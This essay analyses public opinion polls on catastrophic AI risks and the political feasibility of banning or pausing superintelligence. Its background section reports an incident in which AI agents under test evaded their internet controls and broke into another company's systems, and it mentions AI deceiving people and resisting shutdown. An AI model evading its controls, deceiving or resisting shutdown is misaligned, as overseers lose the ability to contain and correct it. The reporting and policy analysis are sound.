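# Public opposition to catastrophic AI outcomes and the political prospects of preventing them

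## The question and its terms

A catastrophic AI outcome is harm from artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of a whole society or humanity: extinction, mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or lasting rule by a few. Most Americans tell pollsters that nobody should build AI far beyond human ability unless its makers first show that it is safe and people can control it. Most also expect somebody to build it. These answers leave open exactly what people reject and whether anyone who could prevent it is likely to.

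In autumn 2025, the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer technology away from extreme risks. The Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. The survey described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Asked what should happen, 64% said that such AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Asked what will happen, 67% expected it to be developed and 23% expected something to prevent it. The two majorities add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents must belong to both.

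The description also mentioned that Meta and OpenAI intend to build such systems, which may have raised the share of respondents who expected them. People who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely than the lowest scorers to expect superhuman AI (77% against 54%) and to call possible extinction a good reason not to build it (79% against 48%), so ignorance of the technology does not explain the pattern. Few respondents expected careful development. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary of the same data, reports that around half expected advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

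These opinions predate 2026, when AI became a mass political question. That July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several models when AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had collaborated, Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By the autumn, even leaders of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say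 AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. President Donald Trump resisted, citing competition with China. After the November elections, an Associated Press report on WPXI's website described a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently and a seven-figure campaign by a new group, Irreplaceable, to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

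### Outcome, risk, technology, pace

A person who objects to AI may be objecting to any of four things. One is an outcome, meaning a state of the world, such as human extinction, which hardly anyone favours. Loss of control is another outcome, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that act in the world. It could lead to extinction or last for centuries without killing anyone.

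A risk is the chance of such an outcome. Two people who find extinction equally terrible may disagree about whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million, and about how large a chance they would accept for the sake of new medicines. The technology at issue here is superintelligence, meaning any AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Pollsters and legislators word this differently ("superhuman AI", "AI smarter than humans"), so their polls and bills do not always cover quite the same systems. Pace is the speed at which developers make their systems more capable, and someone may find it reckless without objecting to the systems it leads to.

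Knowing that people fear an outcome tells us little about which measures they would support to prevent it, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) illustrates. YouGov polled 2,051 US adults in mid-September 2026, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Those two goals are hard to combine unless China slows down too. CBS asked about AI in general, and some of these respondents might well reject superintelligence while accepting other kinds of AI.

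A single person can hold all of these attitudes, though poll totals cannot show how they fit together in an individual's thinking. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to WPXI. His company's decision to keep building AI is coherent if he believes that the remaining 3 in 4 chance is good enough, or that staying out would not make a bad outcome less likely.

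The distinctions matter because people with different objections have reason to ask for different remedies. People who object to the risk can ask for safety tests or an off switch. Those who object to the technology would more naturally ask for a prohibition, meaning a legal ban that either has no end date or lapses only if developers meet stated conditions. Those who object to the pace would most obviously ask for a pause, meaning a temporary halt to developing the most capable systems, with a stated condition for ending it. Rejecting extinction does not by itself imply any remedy, since a person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely has no reason to ask for a law against it.

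In practice, these distinctions blur depending on how a poll asks the question. In June 2026, 82% of likely US voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When the same voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. The first statement and the ban are similar on paper, but voters were offered a milder alternative only to the ban. Anyone who cites only the 82% figure will therefore overestimate the demand for a ban.

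### What makes a measure politically feasible

People who call a ban on superintelligence politically impossible may mean that nobody could ever bring it about, or that it is very unlikely. Political philosophers have tried to separate these claims. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes those agents pursue, and the historical context. They also distinguish a categorical test, which rules proposals out, from a comparative test, which ranks those that remain.

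Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, put the distinction into symbols. Write P(O | A) for the probability of an outcome O given that some agent takes action A. An outcome is feasible in the binary sense, BF, if at least one available action gives it any chance at all:

BF(O) if and only if there exists an action A with P(O | A) > 0

Only hard constraints can push that probability to zero: the laws of logic and of nature, or for a time the absolute limits of a budget or a workforce. A worldwide ban on superintelligence violates none of the timeless ones, and neither does almost any other proposal about AI, so the binary test does very little work. Lawford-Smith therefore prefers a scalar measure, SF, the chance of the outcome given the best action open to any agent:

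SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Soft constraints lower this number, but not to zero. The obvious ones are economic, institutional and cultural, such as an entrenched political system or widely held beliefs that conflict with the reform.

The formula assumes that the agent tries. On Lawford-Smith's account, a legislature's reluctance to pass a law does not make the law less feasible for that legislature, because otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. Other agents' reluctance does count, because it is part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. Suppose a halt works only if the United States and China both join, and there is a 20% chance (an invented number) that China would follow an American halt. The joint halt is then at most 20% feasible for the United States, however determined it is.

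She also counts a group as an agent only if it has a way of making decisions together. In her example, a vineyard's grapes will soon go bad, and a fruit-pickers' union can save the harvest but a single picker cannot. A crowd of people who could each pick some grapes, but who have no way of deciding anything together, is not an agent. A majority in an opinion poll resembles that crowd. It can do nothing about superintelligence until a legislature, a party, a union or another body with a procedure for making decisions acts for it.

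Assuming that the agent tries is a drawback in a forecast, because a parliament that could easily ban superintelligence but never will gets a high score. Research on climate policy has dealt with this by looking at what a measure costs the actors who would have to carry it out. Jewell and Cherp, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, asked whether governments could still keep global warming below 1.5°C, and borrowed the questions "feasible for whom?" and "feasible when and where?" from the philosophers. They then compared each actor's costs with its capacity to bear them. Costs include lost votes and money, and capacity includes wealth and a government's ability to carry out a policy despite opposing interests.

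Their best illustration is the Powering Past Coal Alliance, in which more than 50 countries, cities and states pledged to phase out coal power that does not capture its emissions. Most members had plants older than 35 years and drew less than 20% of their electricity from coal. China, with almost half of the world's coal power, had plants that averaged 12 years old and supplied about 70% of its electricity. The pledges covered less than 1% of the future emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants. The governments that signed were largely those with little to give up, and it is reasonable to suspect the same of companies or states that make promises about AI. Germany's coal exit was expensive, but this exception fits the theory because the government could commit upward of €40 billion to compensate affected communities.

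Jewell and Cherp argue that the usual emphasis on benefits and motivation mistakes desirability for feasibility, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for anyone who puts their hope in polls. If too few actors can bear the costs of a measure, persuading more people that it is desirable will not make it feasible. There are exceptions, which Jewell and Cherp consider rare. Pakistan built a nuclear power plant with an economy of 13 billion dollars, when most countries had needed an economy of more than 50 billion, because India's bomb programme had given it an extremely strong motive. Jewell and Cherp also stress that costs and capacities change, and that a policy can create beneficiaries who then defend and extend it.

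The questions carry over to AI better than the method does. Jewell and Cherp could compare dozens of governments facing a similar decision about coal, but only a handful of companies and governments will decide about superintelligence, so estimates of feasibility for AI are bound to remain rough rankings. In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) acknowledge that scholars of climate policy have not agreed on a definition of feasibility; they define it as "do-able under realistic assumptions". For AI, a workable definition of political feasibility is the likelihood that a measure will pass and stay in force if identifiable actors try to bring that about, given their powers and incentives. The definition includes staying in force because a ban that the next government repeals prevents very little. Whether the actors will try is a separate question, and their incentives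 are the best available evidence on it.

### Four questions about any preventive measure

For any proposed measure, then, one can ask who must act, what they gain or lose by acting, whose action they depend on, and how long it takes. Irreplaceable's demand to halt frontier development can serve as a test case.

For the halt to become law in the United States, Congress has to pass it, and then either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. A single frontier developer could stop its own work without asking anyone, but that would be a different and much smaller measure.

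The developers would lose revenue and perhaps their lead. Members of Congress would gain or lose votes depending on the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects how people vote, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter may want AI under human control and still choose a candidate based on the price of petrol. The companies have no such competing concerns. Economists and political scientists speak of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs when a few gain a lot and many each lose a little or bear a small risk, so the few organise better.

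Trump's objection concerns dependence on others. He opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. This is an argument about a race, in which each developer or state gains by being first and gives up some safety to be faster. Someone who supports the halt as strongly as Irreplaceable does could accept his premise and conclude that the United States should seek an agreement first. The agreement would need verification, which means ways for each party to check that the others are keeping it.

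Even if the other answers are favourable, there may not be enough time. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation, as WPXI reported. His argument assumes that Congress can pass the pause itself quickly. Lawford-Smith includes a time limit in her definition because an outcome may be feasible within twenty years but not within two. Jewell and Cherp expected that most countries could eventually expand renewable energy and nuclear power and phase out coal at the required scale, but almost certainly not within one or two decades, which would be too late for the 1.5°C target. Nobody knows the deadline for preventing an AI catastrophe. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. If they are right, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate will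 come too late to prevent it.

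## Which AI outcomes people reject

The Future of Life Institute's survey offers the most direct evidence on which outcomes people reject, because its questions linked each outcome to the decision whether to build the technology. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, Bryson Gillette showed the 2,000 respondents descriptions of superhuman AI and of a less powerful kind, "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Each description came with lists of possible benefits and risks. Respondents rated each benefit as a good or bad reason to develop that kind of AI, and each risk as a good or bad reason not to.

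The table gives the percentage of respondents who called each item a very good or somewhat good reason. Each row pairs a risk and a benefit that have the same rank but are otherwise unrelated. The figures in brackets are for people with the lowest and then the highest scores on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do.

| AI described | Reason not to develop it | % (low, high) | Reason to develop it | % (low, high) |
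|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level | Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64 (56, 72) | Curing diseases | 83 (68, 91) |
| Expert-level | Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63 (55, 72) | Education and healthcare regardless of location or income | 75 (61, 80) |
| Expert-level | AI systems coordinating and excluding humans | 63 (50, 72) | Accelerating economic growth | 70 (63, 70) |
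| Expert-level | Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61 (52, 69) | Addressing climate change | 66 (57, 67) |
| Expert-level | Mass unemployment | 61 (53, 67) | Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65 (54, 69) |
| Expert-level | Systems improving without human permission | 59 (49, 69) | Competing with other countries | 60 (58, 66) |
| Expert-level | – | – | New institutions for coordination and cooperation | 57 (57, 54) |
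| Superhuman | Potential extinction of humanity | 66 (48, 79) | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67 (59, 69) |
| Superhuman | AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66 (52, 77) | Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66 (54, 71) |
| Superhuman | Concentration of power in whoever creates the technology | 65 (48, 75) | Competing with other countries | 59 (53, 65) |
| Superhuman | Replacing human decision-making | 65 (49, 75) | Ending disease, aging and death | 58 (55, 55) |
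| Superhuman | Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64 (52, 75) | Space exploration and colonization | 56 (51, 58) |
| Superhuman | Transformation of human society and values | 61 (50, 66) | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53 (51, 53) |

Majorities accepted each of the twelve risks as a reason not to build superhuman AI, and each of the thirteen benefits as a reason to build it. Since 66% counted extinction against it and 67% counted scientific progress in its favour, at least 33% must have given both answers. Those answers are consistent, because a decision can have good reasons on both sides. The risk questions alone therefore cannot show how people weigh the risks against the benefits. Only the separate question about what should happen shows that, and 64% answered that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is safe.

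### Why the risks score alike

The twelve risks lie within seven percentage points of one another. The top four risks of superhuman AI lie within one point, less than the survey's margin of error of 2.2 points, so the results can't show which outcome Americans reject most.

Some of the similarity comes from how Bryson Gillette drew up the list. Five of the twelve risks describe a loss of control, so anyone with a settled view of one would give similar answers about the others. The list also combines risks from two kinds of AI. Respondents judged extinction only for superhuman AI and mass unemployment only for expert-level AI, and the five-point gap between them may come from the more frightening description of the technology. Concentrated power and self-improvement, which respondents judged for both kinds, scored two and five points higher for superhuman AI. The table is therefore poor evidence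 that people object more to extinction than to mass unemployment.

Acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked, could also have raised every figure. The questions did not directly ask for agreement, but "very good reason" was the first answer on the scale, and all 25 items won a majority. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), majorities of US adults agreed with opposing statements: 59.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9% that it will allow humanity to push beyond its current limits. But only 39.7% agreed that AI would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't.

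Acquiescence cannot explain everything in the Future of Life Institute's data either. People who agree out of habit should agree with the benefits as readily as with the risks, yet agreement with the benefits ranged from 53% to 83%. Among respondents with the lowest quiz scores, agreement was almost the same for every risk of superhuman AI (48% to 52%), while among those with the highest scores it ranged from 66% for changes in society and values to 79% for extinction. The better-informed respondents seem to have had opinions about particular outcomes, and the least informed something closer to general unease, or no view at all. Including a trivial drawback, such as duller films, would have helped to settle this. If 60% of respondents had also called that a good reason not to build superhuman AI, the 66% for extinction would be much weaker evidence of concern about extinction itself.

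The rise on extinction, from 48% of low scorers to 79% of high scorers, is the largest in the table. It is far too large to be chance, even though low scorers made up only 15% of the sample and high scorers 24%. Learning more about AI may not be what turns people against superhuman AI, however, because the quiz partly measured alarm about AI. It tested whether respondents knew that AI can already deceive humans, which fewer than half did, and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, which even fewer did. A person who believes both has an obvious reason to fear losing control. High scorers also differed in other ways: 53% had a college education, compared with 22% of low scorers. And people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, who used AI often, or who worked in technology tended to hold views similar to those of low scorers.

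### Extinction

Americans distinguish between AI risks much more sharply when pollsters ask how likely each one is. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These differences suggest that respondents were judging each risk separately rather than expressing general unease.

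Extinction came last in a list of likely harms, a year after it tied for first among the reasons not to build superhuman AI. The two results are compatible if many people think that even a modest chance of extinction is reason enough not to build something, which is a sensible view because extinction is irreversible.

Three other polls from 2026 asked about extinction in different words. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey by the magazine The Argument. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) summarises a poll that Politico commissioned from the research firm Public First. Quinnipiac University Poll released the third in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, and the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet gives its sample size.

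| Source | Dates and sample | What respondents rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; 1,202 respondents | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
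| The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |

The polls roughly agree when similar answers are compared. In Politico's poll, 37% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so, compared with 33% in ABC's poll and 27% in The Argument's. Majorities appear only when the count includes people who see a moderate risk (63%) or are at least somewhat concerned (73%). So between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans appear to regard extinction as likely or a high risk, and perhaps another third have milder worries. Even the first group rarely treats extinction as a political priority, since only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their top two issues.

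In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 17% of both the left and the right thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. The left was more likely to call the risk significant (26% against 17%) and slightly more likely to call it moderate (29% against 27%).

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 23% of respondents called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Many of them presumably think the danger isn't real. Others may have misread the scale, which ran from "very good" to "very bad", and picked "very bad" because extinction would be very bad. If so, the 66% figure is slightly too low.

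All of these pollsters mentioned extinction by AI before asking respondents about it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used an open question instead. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked its work and weighted the results to match the adult population. Climate change appeared in 58% of lists, nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids in 25%. Robots or AI appeared in 9%, about as often as natural disasters. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, had earlier asked the same kind of open question, and roughly 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands mentioned AI.

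When YouGov offered people a list of threats in 2023, about 17% picked AI. A smaller share named AI when Rethink Priorities asked without a list, even though nearly all of its respondents named three threats and YouGov's chose about two. Climate change and nuclear weapons also scored differently in the two formats, but AI was one that did better with a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

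In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those asked, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which a new sample explained their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems, often climate change, mattered more, 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, 21.6% said that it was not a threat yet, and 8.8% thought that humans would always control AI. One respondent doubted the danger because Apple's Siri could not reliably take down a text message.

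Three years later, the comment about Siri is out of date. People who answered "not yet" may also have changed their minds since the break-in at Hugging Face, and more Britons might name AI unprompted today than in 2024. People could well still complain that other problems matter more, because that complaint does not depend on how capable AI is.

### Loss of control and misuse

Shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026, The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked US adults what the government's priorities on AI should be. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported, including most Democrats and most Republicans. About as many wanted the government to protect the country's workforce. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly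 fewer to competing with China, so respondents were not just calling everything important. But respondents answered without being told what they might have to give up to keep AI under human control, and someone could answer "extremely important" while believing that an off switch is enough.

When pollsters make people choose, more say they worry about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, even though the poll followed a summer of news about agents that had escaped their controls. CBS News found the same order in September.

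Fear of misuse and fear of losing control of AI can call for different measures. Restricting who may use a powerful model could reduce misuse, but would do nothing about a model that its developer cannot control. A prohibition on superintelligence would address both dangers from superintelligent systems, but criminals could still use the weaker systems that already exist. A politician who learns only that voters fear harm from AI does not know which measure they want.

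### Power in the hands of a few

Lasting rule by a small group is a catastrophic outcome even if nobody dies. The closest item in any of these polls is the Future of Life Institute's "concentration of power in whoever creates technology", which 65% considered a good reason not to build superhuman AI. For expert-level AI, 63% said the same of an item that combined power with wealth. That item could have attracted people who dislike billionaires but don't expect them to take lasting control.

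Suspicion of AI companies is widespread. In a poll on 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Some 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. Fewer chose scientific and medical advances (71%) or making tasks easier (68%). In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% did not trust them much. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports that, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

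Distrust of this sort is much weaker than a belief that AI companies could seize lasting power. People may just think the companies are greedy, as they might think banks or airlines are. Economic inequality is also the most partisan risk in the ABC poll, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI will increase it. A campaign against concentrated power might therefore do better with Republicans if it focused on control over people's lives rather than the distribution of income.

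### Jobs

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humanity. Polls suggest that people typically worry more about AI taking jobs than about it turning on humanity.

In a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026, 70% thought that advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share was highest among Gen Z, the youngest adults, at 81%. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 56% of voters thought that AI hurts US job creation and 21% thought that it helps.

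People worry less about their own jobs. In the March poll, 30% of employed Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. More people express worry when the question covers more than obsolescence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. In June, half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work (Lange and Rozen, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, Reuters, 2026).

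A loss of some jobs is much less severe than mass unemployment, and even mass unemployment would not in itself be catastrophic in the sense used here, because a society could recover from it or learn to support people who do not work. It matters politically because many more people expect it than expect extinction, and CBS News found that those who think AI will take jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Yet it ranked near the bottom of the reasons not to build expert-level AI, at 61%. People can expect a harm without thinking it should stop the technology, perhaps because governments have dealt with unemployment before.

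Across two survey waves in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults what impact they expected AI to have in 13 areas over the next ten years. It surveyed 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 took part both times. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), medical research was the only area in which more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). For jobs, 12% expected a positive impact and 58% a negative one. The corresponding figures were 11% and 61% for children's safety online, and 6% and 69% for privacy and data security. The 13 areas did not include extinction or loss of control.

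Overall expectations barely changed between the waves. The share of respondents who expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who expected it to be positive rose from 17% to 18%, differences that chance could easily explain. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so a growing local grievance evidently does not always change opinions about AI as a whole. However, the second wave ended in July, too early to capture much of the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

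### Weapons, surveillance and machine decisions

The Future of Life Institute combined "military surveillance and automated weapons" into one survey item, which 61% accepted as a reason not to develop expert-level AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the two separately in March and got different answers. A slight majority opposed the military's use of AI to select targets (51% to 36%), while the public split almost evenly on military surveillance for security purposes (45% in favour, 44% against). Gen Z opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while people born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%.

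Opposition to surveillance seems to depend on who is doing it and why. The public is evenly divided over military surveillance but nearly united in expecting AI to damage personal privacy. Quinnipiac's question mentioned security and did not say whom the military would watch, so some supporters probably had foreign enemies in mind. None of these polls asked about an AI-run police state, which would be the catastrophic form of surveillance.

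Americans are more firmly against handing decisions over to AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of respondents would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules.

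People seem to want a human involved even when an AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone and 14% on the human alone, while 81% wanted both. This makes it easier to believe the 65% who counted the replacement of human decision-making against superhuman AI, because people gave a similar answer about a situation they can picture.

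In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That could happen even with humans formally in charge of everything, if they came to approve every AI recommendation. A rule requiring human supervision, which the Rutgers respondents appear to want, would not prevent it.

### Outside the United States

British opinion looks broadly similar to American opinion, although the best recent survey is more about the economy than human survival. In 2026 research by King's College London, 24% of the public thought AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In the same research, 41% were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. Most (57%) expected widespread unemployment, half expected AI's impact to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest.

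Two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slowed development. More than half supported guaranteeing retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and funding it with a tax on the companies that replace them. Women were much more pessimistic than the public as a whole. Only 18% considered AI positive for humanity, and 44% disagreed. University students were more hopeful than the general public (43% positive), whereas in the United States the young tend to be the most pessimistic. But students are a select group of young people, and King's College London did not compare them with other Britons their age.

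In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on public attitudes and found that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. They urge caution about such comparisons. Their review was not systematic and concentrated on North America and Europe, and they describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in AI surveys. They also drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, before the systems that alarmed Americans in 2026 existed.

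Chinese people could view AI favourably in general and still reject extinction or a loss of control. Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey were enthusiastic about cures for disease but still counted the dangers as reasons not to build the technology. A Chinese survey that asked only about general attitudes would miss any such combination. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people in both countries the same questions about the same outcomes, with equally strong wording in each language.

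Even then, the answers from China would be harder to interpret. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, and some respondents may be unwilling to criticise it to a stranger, particularly when asked whether the state should stop something. This would make the public look more content than it is, and nobody could tell by how much from the survey alone. But some of the optimism could well be genuine, since people whom technology has made richer within their own lifetimes have reason to expect that to continue.

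## Which preventive policies people support

Two polls from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. About a week later, a CBS News poll found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely.

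Both results can be right. The bill would halt advanced development only until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and it would permanently ban only superintelligence. CBS asked about stopping AI in general, and a voter could support the bill without wanting that.

Other polls from the same twelve months offered different choices. The Future of Life Institute asked when, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, asked voters to choose between two policies at a time. Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing and continuing.

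| Source | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Develop superhuman AI never, only once it is confirmed safe and controllable, or on easier terms | 30% never, about 34% only once safe |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
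| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Common Dreams | For or against the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% for, 25% against |
| The Blaze | Pause AI development, or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% unsure |
| CBS News | What should happen to AI development in general | Very few for stopping it, more for slowing it |

Some of these pollsters had an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute, which wants stronger regulation, paid for its own survey. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also designed and ran its own, and its *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" for action. CBS and Politico are news organisations with no obvious interest in the result. Common Dreams did not say who paid for the Data for Progress poll or print the question, so its readers could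 not tell whether voters heard Sanders's name or any argument against the bill.

A sponsor with a cause is more likely to influence a poll by choosing the questions than by falsifying the answers. In 2023, AIPI hired YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results matched closely. The match is reassuring about AIPI's respondents, who come from online panels that anyone can join, but it doesn't show that the questions were fair, since YouGov used the same ones.

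What respondents read beforehand also matters. The Future of Life Institute told its respondents that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It added that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the three choices about bans and guardrails come after a long series of items that mention bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks. One item asks people to agree that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. These earlier items may have made "no regulation" sound reckless, but they are less likely to explain why voters preferred guardrails to a ban, since both options offer safety.

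### How the alternatives change the answer

In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 15 most want a ban on more powerful AI, 55 most want strict regulation, and 30 most want light rules or none. All 55 who most want strict regulation would rather have a ban than no rules.

If a pollster offers only a ban or nothing, the 55 people who prefer strict regulation join the 15 who prefer a ban, and 70 of the 100 choose the ban. If the pollster offers all three policies, 15 choose the ban. If the choice is between a ban and strict regulation, the 30 who prefer nothing join the 55, and the ban loses by 85 to 15. A newspaper could truthfully report that 70% or 15% of voters chose a ban, even though nobody changed their mind.

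The 70% figure depends on how many people in the middle group would prefer a ban to doing nothing. If only half did, the ban would get about 42 votes and lose.

AIPI's results are similar to the example. Respondents preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% preferred the identically worded ban to mandatory guardrails. Guardrails beat both alternatives, which makes them a Condorcet winner, an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

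The institute ran a similar test on data centres. It found that 57% of voters wanted no new data centres in their community when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the alternative was one whose AI would be subject to guardrails. This ban lost only a third of its support, which suggests that opponents of data centres are more attached to their ban than opponents of powerful AI are to theirs. Some opponents of data centres presumably object to the noise, water use or electricity bills, which rules for AI models would not reduce.

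Support for banning superintelligence may be higher than the fifth of Americans who back AIPI's ban, which covers every system more powerful than today's, including slightly better chatbots. A voter could reject that ban and still want to outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but only 17% said this of expert-level AI. The 30% chose this answer even though the same question offered the milder option of waiting until superhuman AI is confirmed safe.

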